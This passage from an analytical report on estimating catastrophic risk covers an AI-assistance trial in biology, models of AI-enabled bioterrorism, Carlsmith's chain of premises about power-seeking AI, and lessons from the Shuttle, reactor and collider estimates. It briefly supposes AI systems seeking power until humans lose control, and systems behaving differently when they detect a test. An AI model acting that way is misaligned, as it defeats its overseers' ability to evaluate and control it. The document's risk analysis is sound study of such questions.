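The official should probably tell the panel's members the result and ask them for a new estimate and for what they think explains the surprise. Some decisions can be made in the meantime. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, a measure that halves one year's risk of it is worth about $1 billion if the risk is 0.3% and about $5 billion if it is 1.5%. Any measure that costs less than $1 billion is therefore worth buying now, and only those that cost between $1 billion and $5 billion need to wait for the panel's answer.

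It would have been better to decide in advance what should follow if AI passed the test, as some AI developers try to do with their capability thresholds. Experts who thought the result was at least five years away had little reason to plan for it.

### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial can show whether an AI system that does well on tests also helps beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

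The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

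The trial's failure to find a significant effect is only weak evidence against AI doubling the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling. Suppose an official thinks AI is equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. A trial like this would find no significant effect 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds and about 95% of the time if it makes no difference, so the likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. The official should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to only about 40%. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation gives 22%.

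The success rates were lower than experts and superforecasters had predicted. In a companion survey, they expected 12% of people to finish without AI and 27% to finish with it. Forecasters therefore seem to have overestimated how much AI would help a beginner, though they had underestimated how soon the same generation of AI would pass the virology test. This makes the second explanation for the panel's surprise more plausible, at least in part.

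Parry and colleagues report that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the trial. The range of estimates also became much narrower, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may be due to conformity.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for it to analyse. The AI systems tested are now more than a year old. But the tasks were simpler than the real work, and the laboratory was already equipped, so success in the trial doesn't show that somebody could do the real work alone.

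### Righetti's six inputs

Righetti calculates the multiplier instead of asking people to estimate it. His model covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups, and it counts epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths. The panel's threshold was 100,000, but the difference matters little because about 95% of the epidemics in his model kill more than that.

No such attack has ever happened, so the risk without AI also has to be estimated. Fifty years without an attack would rule out only yearly risks above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Righetti therefore builds the baseline from six inputs and grades the evidence for each.

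| Input | Main sources | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with each level of training and enough money | US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | High |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | Expert interviews, the institute's panel, earlier estimates | Low |
| Share whom nobody would stop | Past terrorist plots and other crimes | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Past cases, other kinds of violence, the panel | Low |
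| Chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic | Mostly private conversations with experts | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | Records of natural epidemics | High |

The first and last inputs come mainly from counts, though the last also assumes that a deliberate epidemic would be about as deadly as a natural one. The others combine counts with a good deal of judgement. For example, Righetti estimated how long people would persist from past plots and the panel's answers, then checked these against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

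The share who would try is the hardest to estimate. From past cases, Righetti estimates that people with science degrees make about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents give a rate of about 0.1, and he settles on 0.03. Some forecasters on the panel gave answers as high as 100 per million. He thinks they may have misread the question, and gives more weight to the reference classes.

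The historical record supports him. With his other inputs, 100 attempts per million would mean about one successful attack every year, which plainly has not happened.

Righetti multiplies the first five inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees and everybody else. The three results combined give his estimate of 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

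He then supposes that AI passes two thresholds: it raises the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory by 10 percentage points in a randomised trial, and it helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. The central estimate rises to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%.

The large overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean AI might make no difference, because most of the uncertain inputs appear in both calculations. If Righetti's figure for the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic is twice as high as it should be, both results should be halved, and the multiplier stays at about 7. The model is therefore better evidence about the multiplier than about the risk itself. But an official deciding how much to spend needs the increase in risk, which depends on both.

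Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their combined medians were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and the experts alone gave 0.2% and 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. They also disagreed so much on some inputs that their 90% ranges did not overlap.

### Why the inputs don't multiply to the totals

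A reader who tries to check the model with a calculator will get slightly different answers. These are the central inputs, with arrows showing what Righetti changes when AI passes his thresholds:

| | Biology doctorates | Science degrees | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Nobody would stop them | 67% | 26% | 26% |
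| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempt becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For people with doctorates, the yearly risk without AI is:

150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 × 0.2 = 0.12%

The other two groups add 0.03% and 0.01%, so the total is 0.16%, compared with Righetti's 0.15%. With AI, the total is 1.14%, compared with his 1.05%.

Some of the discrepancy comes from rounding. For example, the 20% in the last row is rounded from 16%, the product of three judged probabilities (40%, 50% and 80%). Righetti also gives different values for the same input in different places, such as 26% and 33% for the third row. His summary tables describe that row as the share who would be caught, but his calculation uses it as the share who would not be.

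The larger discrepancies come from mixing medians and means. Righetti's results are the medians of 100,000 simulated runs, and medians don't add up the way single numbers do. If two groups are each equally likely to pose a yearly risk of 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the median for each is 0.1%, but there is a better than even chance that at least one poses a risk of 1%. The median of the total is therefore 1.01%, about five times the sum of the medians. Similarly, in Righetti's model, the median yearly chances of an attack from the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which add up to 0.5%, but the median for the three groups combined is 1%.

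The estimate of deaths shows the opposite effect. Righetti reports 2,000 deaths a year, but an epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people on average, and 0.15% of that is 3,750. That average is roughly the mean of a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The median is nearer one million, because a few enormous epidemics raise the mean without affecting the median much.

An official who wants to estimate the average loss needs the mean probability rather than the median. If Righetti's results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the widths of his ranges imply mean probabilities of about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it. Both are more than twice his medians.

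### How much a trial could settle

Righetti's laboratory threshold refers to the result of a trial, but the trial would measure only one of the changes that he makes. Adding them one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Change | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.16% |
| More science graduates could succeed in a laboratory | 0.47% |
| More people in the other two groups could too | 0.69% |
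| More people without doctorates would try | 1.14% |

A trial that found the 10-point rise would support only the first step, from 0.16% to 0.47%, which is about a third of the total increase. The rest depends on Righetti's judgement. He assumes, reasonably, that AI able to help science graduates would also help other people, and that more people would try something once it became easier. But he has no measurement to support doubling the number who would try, and that assumption alone accounts for nearly half of the increase. He says that such effects will be hard to measure, and that ignoring them could lead to a large underestimate.

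The planning threshold doesn't change any of the numbers. Righetti leaves the share of people whom nobody would stop unchanged, reasoning that the lower ability of the extra people who got that far would roughly cancel out AI's help.

Righetti is a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues, which is close to the kind he had in mind. Its main result was a fall of 1.4 points, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about a 10-point fall to a 7-point rise. At face value, the AI of mid-2025 had not passed his laboratory threshold, yet o3 had already met the panel's condition. That summer, an official could therefore have started from 1.5% if the estimate was tied to a written test, or from 0.15% if it was tied to a laboratory trial. The trial seems the better guide because it is closer to what an attacker would have to do.

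The trial does much less to narrow the estimate of risk. If AI multiplies the laboratory success of everybody without a doctorate by 1.42, the total risk rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. The ends of the interval, 0.74 and 2.62, give 0.15% and 0.23%. Righetti's range for the risk without AI runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, and the trial hardly affects it. He attributes the width of his ranges mainly to uncertainty about how many people with doctorates would try and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, neither of which a laboratory trial can measure.

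The trial might even be a reason to raise the baseline. Without AI, 6.6% of the novices finished the core tasks, whereas Righetti assumes 1% of science graduates could succeed. The figures aren't really comparable, because Hong and colleagues simplified the tasks and paid people to keep coming for eight weeks. Righetti expects most would-be attackers to give up sooner.

His model does match forecasters' estimates of the effect of a much stronger result. Parry and colleagues' respondents thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement with AI, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. In Righetti's model, making science graduates five times as likely to succeed while changing nothing else multiplies the total by 1.8. In both cases the risk grows far less than the ability, because other obstacles remain and most of the baseline risk comes from people who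 already have the skills.

### A chain of premises without a base rate

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI also multiplies a chain of probabilities, but he had nothing to count. His argument has six premises about the years to 2070, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outdo people at important tasks (65%).
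- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

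The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Righetti's chain begins with a count of people and ends with the record of past epidemics, so an outsider can check at least those parts, which isn't possible with Carlsmith's 40%. However, Carlsmith doesn't have to assume that a new kind of AI will behave like anything in the past, and a reader who rejects one of his premises can change its probability and keep the rest.

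A common objection to such arguments is that the number of premises largely determines the answer. Suppose the right probability for each premise is 95%, but a cautious forecaster who dislikes extreme numbers says 85%. With six premises, the product falls from 74% to 38%. If the forecaster splits each premise in two and gives all twelve 85%, the product falls to 14%, although the argument is the same. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump's win alone doesn't prove that the 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, and should have better than even odds at the fourth.

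Righetti's model is open to the same objection. In one of his checks on the share of people whom nobody would stop, he assumes four independent obstacles, with a 30% chance of failing at each. The chance of passing all four is 0.7^4, or 24%. With eight obstacles, it would be 6%. He recognises that people who pass one difficult obstacle are probably more able than average, and that treating the obstacles as independent therefore makes the result too low.

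People can also use the objection too freely. If a catastrophe really does require six separate things to happen, it is less likely than any one of them, and leaving out steps would hide that. The forecaster has to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith tries to do. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the forecaster would have to add other routes.

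An official can test how much the number of steps affects the answer by asking the same person about larger pieces of the argument. Carlsmith's probabilities for his first three premises multiply to 21%, and those for his last three to 25%. If he would give very different answers when asked about each half directly, his 5% estimate depends heavily on how he divided the argument. Righetti ran a similar test with his reviewers. After they had estimated the inputs, he showed them the product and asked for an overall judgement, and several gave one that differed from it.

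### Harms that nobody has imagined yet

All of these models start from a harm that somebody has already described, whereas *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses harms that nobody has. It divides harmful events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on the historical record sees only the first kind. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb for the belief that nothing can happen that is worse than the worst past event.

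Their proposal resembles an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. It sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened, such as a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, and asks what their losses would be. Carpenter and colleagues would have one group write such stories about AI, over and over, while a separate group of underwriters estimates how often each kind of event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would then add the results to the losses expected from known events:

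expected yearly loss = (frequency × average loss) for observed events + (frequency × average loss) for imagined events

Suppose the underwriters think a newly imagined disaster would happen once in a thousand years and cost $1 trillion. It adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who doesn't speculate may still notice part of the danger, and if π is the share noticed, the analyst's estimate is too low by:

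(1 − π) × frequency × average loss

With π at 0.2, the shortfall is $800 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues expect the benefit to be largest in the early rounds, because other analysts will gradually think of some of the same disasters.

The formula may overstate the value of speculation because it measures the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate. If the underwriters have misjudged the risk of the imagined disasters, the formula doesn't show that ignoring them is a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a loss that hasn't happened, but they assume that errors average out to zero, making the estimate less precise without biasing it. People may well err in the same direction, though. The officials in Friedman's study tended to believe whatever statement they were asked about, and a vivid story could make that worse. Keeping the underwriters separate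 from the writers should help, because people who have spent weeks on a story are bad judges of how likely it is.

Adding up scenarios also creates the reverse of the problem with premises. If underwriters never assign less than 0.1% a year to a story they have just read, a hundred stories add up to about 10% a year, however far-fetched they are. Stories that describe nearly the same disaster would count it several times. A story as specific as a bomb on one corner on one morning has almost no chance of coming true, so the underwriters have to price the whole class of similar events, and somebody has to decide how wide that class is.

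The agency could check for this by asking some underwriters for the total risk of AI disasters before they read any stories, and comparing their answer with the sum of the others' prices. A large gap would show that the number of stories was affecting the result, but not which group was closer to the truth.

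## What institutions did with estimates for earlier new technologies

Long before AI, institutions had to weigh historical records against risk estimates for new technologies, and in some cases the outcome is now clear. Before the Space Shuttle had flown, NASA needed to estimate how often one would crash. American nuclear regulators needed to estimate the chance of a meltdown when almost no reactors had melted down, and physicists had to show that new particle colliders would not destroy the Earth.

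### The Space Shuttle's rockets

NASA's Space Shuttle launched with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, a type of rocket that already had a long record. The physicist Richard Feynman discussed that record in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. The count included the first flights of new rockets, whose faults engineers later fixed, so Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since every shuttle had two boosters, the risk per flight was twice the risk per rocket.

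NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces how NASA's estimates of booster failure came to be so far below the historical rate. NASA needed estimates because it planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe, and a presidential directive required a safety review for any launch of nuclear material. The first study, by a contractor, found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract decided to assume 1 in 1,000 for each booster instead, because some of the rockets in the record were 10 to 20 years old. It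 also considered 1 in 10,000, reasoning that NASA had improved the boosters' design and manufacture to make them safe enough for a crew.

In 1983 a second contractor, working for the Air Force, complained that the first study had presented the launch data and then disregarded them, with "no quantitative justification at all". The second contractor estimated the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100. NASA's own analysis in 1985 nevertheless estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fracture in a booster's casing or joints, a failure similar to the one that destroyed Challenger.

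The committee's objection about the old rockets was reasonable, and Feynman also adjusted the record for early design errors. But lowering the estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000 assumes that the improvements would prevent 95% of failures, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 assumes they would prevent 99.95%. NASA had no data to support either assumption. Its officials argued that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer told Congress that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000 and called that figure "our design objective".

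Giving the record even a little weight would have changed the estimate. Suppose an official gave a weight of 0.1 to the record's 1 in 50 and 0.9 to the managers' 1 in 100,000. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for each booster. Averaging the log odds gives about 1 in 47,000, which would have reassured almost anyone. The Shuttle is only one case, but it supports averaging probabilities when the new estimate comes from an argument that may be wrong.

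If anything, the boosters being new was a reason to expect more failures at first. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, studied how failure rates change as systems mature. Of 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, 390 failed, or about 1 in 11, and failures were most common early in a rocket's life. For the launchers they examined, the risk typically halved after about 40 flights. The American Delta rocket started with few hidden faults because it was based on an older rocket, the Thor, and its designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches.

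### Treating near misses as evidence of safety

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rings, which the design did not allow for. These were precursor events in this report's terms, but NASA's officials took them as reassurance. The worst erosion they considered was a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, so they said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

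NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, which analysts had fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising even if everything else in the formula was right.

NASA could learn very little about the shuttle's risk from the 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the probability of 24 straight successes was 0.99^24, or 79%. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the probability was almost 100%. The successes therefore favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. With the loss on the 25th flight included, the record favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1. Before anyone died, NASA could have learned much more from the O-ring erosion on earlier flights than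 from the fact that those flights succeeded.

Price recounts that the day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to be below freezing, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, argued for hours that the cold would make the O-rings too dangerous. Their managers at first agreed to recommend a delay. NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

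The engineers were also at a disadvantage because NASA expected figures from anyone who wanted to stop a launch. Jones notes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the formal process required quantitative data rather than engineers' concerns. According to IEEE Spectrum, such data were scarce because NASA did not believe in statistical risk analysis and so had not collected the data needed for it. A lack of evidence that an AI system is dangerous may likewise mean only that nobody has looked for it.

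### Why NASA distrusted risk estimates

NASA had reasons to distrust numerical estimates of risk. During the Apollo programme, it hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back. The answer was less than 5%. A former deputy chief engineer told IEEE Spectrum that NASA's administrator ended the work because he feared that publishing the number would do irreparable harm.

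Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 10 million, so the estimate was far too low for the missions that flew. It may have been more accurate for the spacecraft as it stood when General Electric did the calculation. Jones credits Apollo's success partly to the engineers' alarm about the danger, which led them to take extreme care.

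Jones goes further and blames the Shuttle disasters on the decision to stop risk analysis. Without that analysis, he argues, designers put the crew next to the rockets instead of above them and provided no way to escape during launch. This explanation seems too simple. IEEE Spectrum and Jones himself describe how NASA had to promise cheap, routine flights to keep a sceptical Congress paying for the programme. A good risk analysis would have made that promise harder to believe, but NASA might still have built the same vehicle because it had so little money.

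The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed the agency's procedures, although she had started from the idea that they broke the rules, as Jones explains. She also found that the agency had become used to O-ring damage because each flight with damage had ended safely, and she called this the normalisation of deviance. An official who obeys every rule could make the same mistake with AI incidents.

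### How the estimates compare with 135 flights

The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. That is 1 loss in about 68 flights. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about 1 in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
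|---|---|
| NASA's managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA's engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| Contractor's study after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
| Updated study, 1995 | 1 in 248 |
| NASA's risk model, 2009 | 1 in 85 |
| Actual losses, 1981–2011 | 1 in 68 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports the two studies done between the accidents. In it, NASA's director of shuttle operations gives the agency's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, so even NASA's staff did not agree on what the official figure had been. The lower risk in the 1995 update reflected improvements to the boosters and the orbiter. If the update's figure of 1 in 248 was right, the chance of at least one loss in the 40 or so flights up to and including Columbia's last was about 15%, so Columbia's loss does not prove that the update was wrong.

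The 2009 figure comes from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others had contributed to the model, and the estimate's 90% range ran from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Hamlin and colleagues say the estimate agrees closely with the flight history, which was then two losses in 129 flights. However, the model's builders knew about both accidents, so the agreement is a weak test of how well such a model predicts.

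NASA later used this kind of model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and then fell in steps after accidents revealed them. The figures, reproduced by Benjamin and colleagues, put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. By one of the last flights, in 2011, it was 1 in 90, according to a presentation by Orr (2015). The risk also rose at times, including by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, which unexpectedly caused more debris to hit the orbiter. A change made for other reasons had made the earlier flight record a less reliable guide to later risk, and the same could happen when a developer updates an AI system.

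Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites a newspaper report in which the Shuttle's programme manager says of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". He is partly right. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that if NASA had built a detailed risk model just before Challenger's last flight, it would still have understated the risk by a factor of five. But the safety officer's simple count, in which 1 in 25 rockets failed, gives about 1 in 12 when doubled for the Shuttle's two boosters. This matches the later analysis's figure for the first flight only by coincidence, because that analysis also covers dangers such as debris, but the count would have been a better guide than the model.

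The later analysis may be too pessimistic. If every early shuttle flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing the first 24 without one. Either NASA was lucky or the flights were somewhat safer than the model implies. Analysts who know how two shuttles were lost will also naturally give those two causes a high probability.

### The Reactor Safety Study

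In the 1970s, nuclear regulators had too little operating history to show that meltdowns were very rare. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). No full-size plant had melted down, but 300 reactor-years without a meltdown would rule out only risks above about 1% per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, used a model to estimate the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, far lower than the record could confirm.

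The Nuclear Regulatory Commission at first accepted the study, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen had led. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979) describes how supporters of nuclear power widely quoted the study's executive summary, written for lay readers, to show that reactors were extremely safe. After critics objected, the commission set up a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978 and approved of the general method. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.

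The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent Congress the resulting policy statement on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and said it no longer regarded the figure for the overall risk as reliable. *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme by the MacNeil/Lehrer Report, made the change sound more sweeping. It reported that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the report, without mentioning that this referred to the summary.

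The commission had, in effect, given less weight to the study's total risk estimate but kept its method for finding weak points in a plant. This was a sensible response to the Lewis group's findings, because a model can show which of two faults is more dangerous even when nobody trusts its total. Ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The commission kept using risk models after the accident, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using them more widely.

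### Which meltdowns to count

Benjamin and colleagues compare the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 with the later accident record. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents in which cores melted: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 in 5,000, four times the study's figure, though other reasonable ways of counting give different rates.

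| What the analyst counts | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the study |
|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |
| Each of Fukushima's three melted reactors separately | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 times |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Only accidents from causes already known | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

Fukushima counts as one accident in an estimate of how often disasters happen, and as three in an estimate of how often reactors melt down. The study estimated the risk per reactor, which favours counting three. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not independent evidence about how often reactors fail.

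In the last row, Benjamin and colleagues exclude Three Mile Island, because the study had not considered the poor instruments in the control room, and Chernobyl, because risk models did not yet cover the kind of actions its operators took. Excluding them helps to check how well the study handled the dangers it included. But it would be a mistake to use the exclusions to defend the study's total, since an official wants to know how often reactor cores will melt for any reason, including reasons the modellers missed.

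The argument for leaving out Chernobyl is stronger, because the study was about American reactors and the Soviet design was very different. An analyst who excludes the accident should also exclude the operating years of reactors of that type, or the remaining rate will look too low.

The third row has the opposite bias, because it stops the count soon after the second accident. Benjamin and colleagues use it to suggest that the risk has fallen since the early years. That is plausible, but three accidents are too few to show it. If the rate had never changed, at least two of the three would still have occurred within the first 4,000 reactor-years about 18% of the time.

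Even the comparison in the first row is uncertain. With three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 reactor-years, which just includes the study's estimate. After nearly forty years, the record suggests that the study was too optimistic but does not prove it. Officials should not expect experience to settle arguments about rare AI disasters any faster.

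### Colliders and cosmic rays

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything around it into more of itself. The machine had no operating record. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. Two groups of physicists argued in 1999 that if such collisions were dangerous, the Moon or the stars would not have survived. One group put the risk at no more than about 1 in 50 million.

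The physicist Adrian Kent criticised these assessments in 2004. With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million meant 120 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment that they expected to kill 120 people. The 1 in 50 million was an upper limit rather than a best estimate, so the true expected number may have been far lower, but the physicists had offered the limit as proof of safety. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone assessed an experiment, and wanted the assessors to include experts with no stake in it.

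Cosmic-ray collisions also differ from collider collisions in how fast their products move. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Moon or break apart. A collider collides two beams head on, so a dangerous product could be almost stationary and stay on Earth.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, addressed this difference in a 2008 safety review of its Large Hadron Collider. The reviewers calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's full experimental programmes. For collision products that might escape the Earth, they relied on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving particles. CERN opened the collider that year, and it has caused no such disaster.

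The Earth's survival alone would not have met Kent's objection. A hundred thousand programmes without a disaster would, at 95% confidence, rule out only risks above about 3 in 100,000 per programme. With the world's population at the time, a risk of that size meant an average of about 200,000 deaths per programme. The evidence from stars is much stronger because there are so many of them. It also avoids most of the anthropic shadow, because people could be alive to see that a distant star had vanished, but not that the Earth had.

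Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments covers the remaining chance of an error in the physics. The 2008 review reduced this chance by using separate arguments about different objects, though a mistake in a theory the arguments share would affect them all.

### What outside review achieved

The Air Force's contractor identified the fault in NASA's booster estimate almost three years before Challenger, but it had no power to change the estimate, and NASA used an even lower figure two years later. The Lewis group had more influence, probably because the regulator had asked for the review and could act on it in public. CERN's reviewers were mostly its own physicists. A committee of outside scientists endorsed their report, but that committee advises CERN, so the endorsement only partly met Kent's demand for people without a stake.

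NASA's Shuttle programme had a good example of independent checking. Feynman found that a separate group tested the flight software as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. He considered these checks to be of the highest quality. By contrast, when engineers found cracks in the blades of the main engines' pumps, officials relaxed the rule for how long the blades could run. According to Orr's figures, NASA later estimated that the first flight had carried a 1 in 600 risk of a fatal software error, so good checking had not made that risk negligible.

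Kent proposes agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance, but officials may then report the agreed limit as their estimate of the actual risk. NASA officials did this with the Shuttle's target of 1 in 100,000. Whoever sets the limit for an AI system should therefore not also estimate whether the system meets it.

### Famous cases and the comparison with AI

Writers remember the Shuttle because it failed, which makes institutions look worse at using risk estimates than they are. If engineers gave a much higher risk than managers did on 100 projects and five ended in disaster, books and inquiries would cover those five, where the managers were wrong, and readers would learn nothing about the other 95. Apollo and the colliders, where someone warned of a disaster that did not happen, only partly correct this bias because they are famous too.

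Benjamin and colleagues' figures suggest smaller errors for less famous systems. Each figure is the ratio of the total risk early in a system's life to the part that came from causes people understood at the time. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, 3 for the American Atlas, roughly 3 for army equipment such as helicopters and radar, and close to 1 for the Delta. The ratios were meant to help engineers add a margin for unknown dangers to a model's estimate. An official could try multiplying a model-based estimate for AI by a number in this range, although the ratios come from machines whose parts engineers can test one at a time.

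Price compares Challenger and AI most directly, as part of his case for taking improbable disasters seriously, but he also notes how they differ. Thiokol's engineers were experts on the part that failed. Many of the people worried about AI are leading scientists, but their expertise is less direct because the system they fear does not exist yet. NASA also had procedures and named people responsible for listening to its engineers, though they failed to do so, while Price found no comparable institutions for AI when he wrote in 2024. Challenger put seven lives at risk, compared with eight billion for AI.

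He understates the difference in the evidence for the probabilities when he thinks it is only one of degree because the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either. They had no such trials of the Shuttle, but they had the record of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets. Feynman could also estimate the risk from the main engines using tests. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since each mission lasted about 500 seconds, that gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

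AI developers can also count failures in tests, and Feynman's method should work well for ordinary malfunctions. It works less well for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test, or for a catastrophe that depends on how millions of people use the system. There is also no natural record of AI catastrophes comparable to the record of cosmic ray collisions. The closest comparison may be the arrival of humans among other animals, but that happened once, over thousands of years, and nobody has checked how similar it is to AI as carefully as physicists checked the speed of a strangelet.

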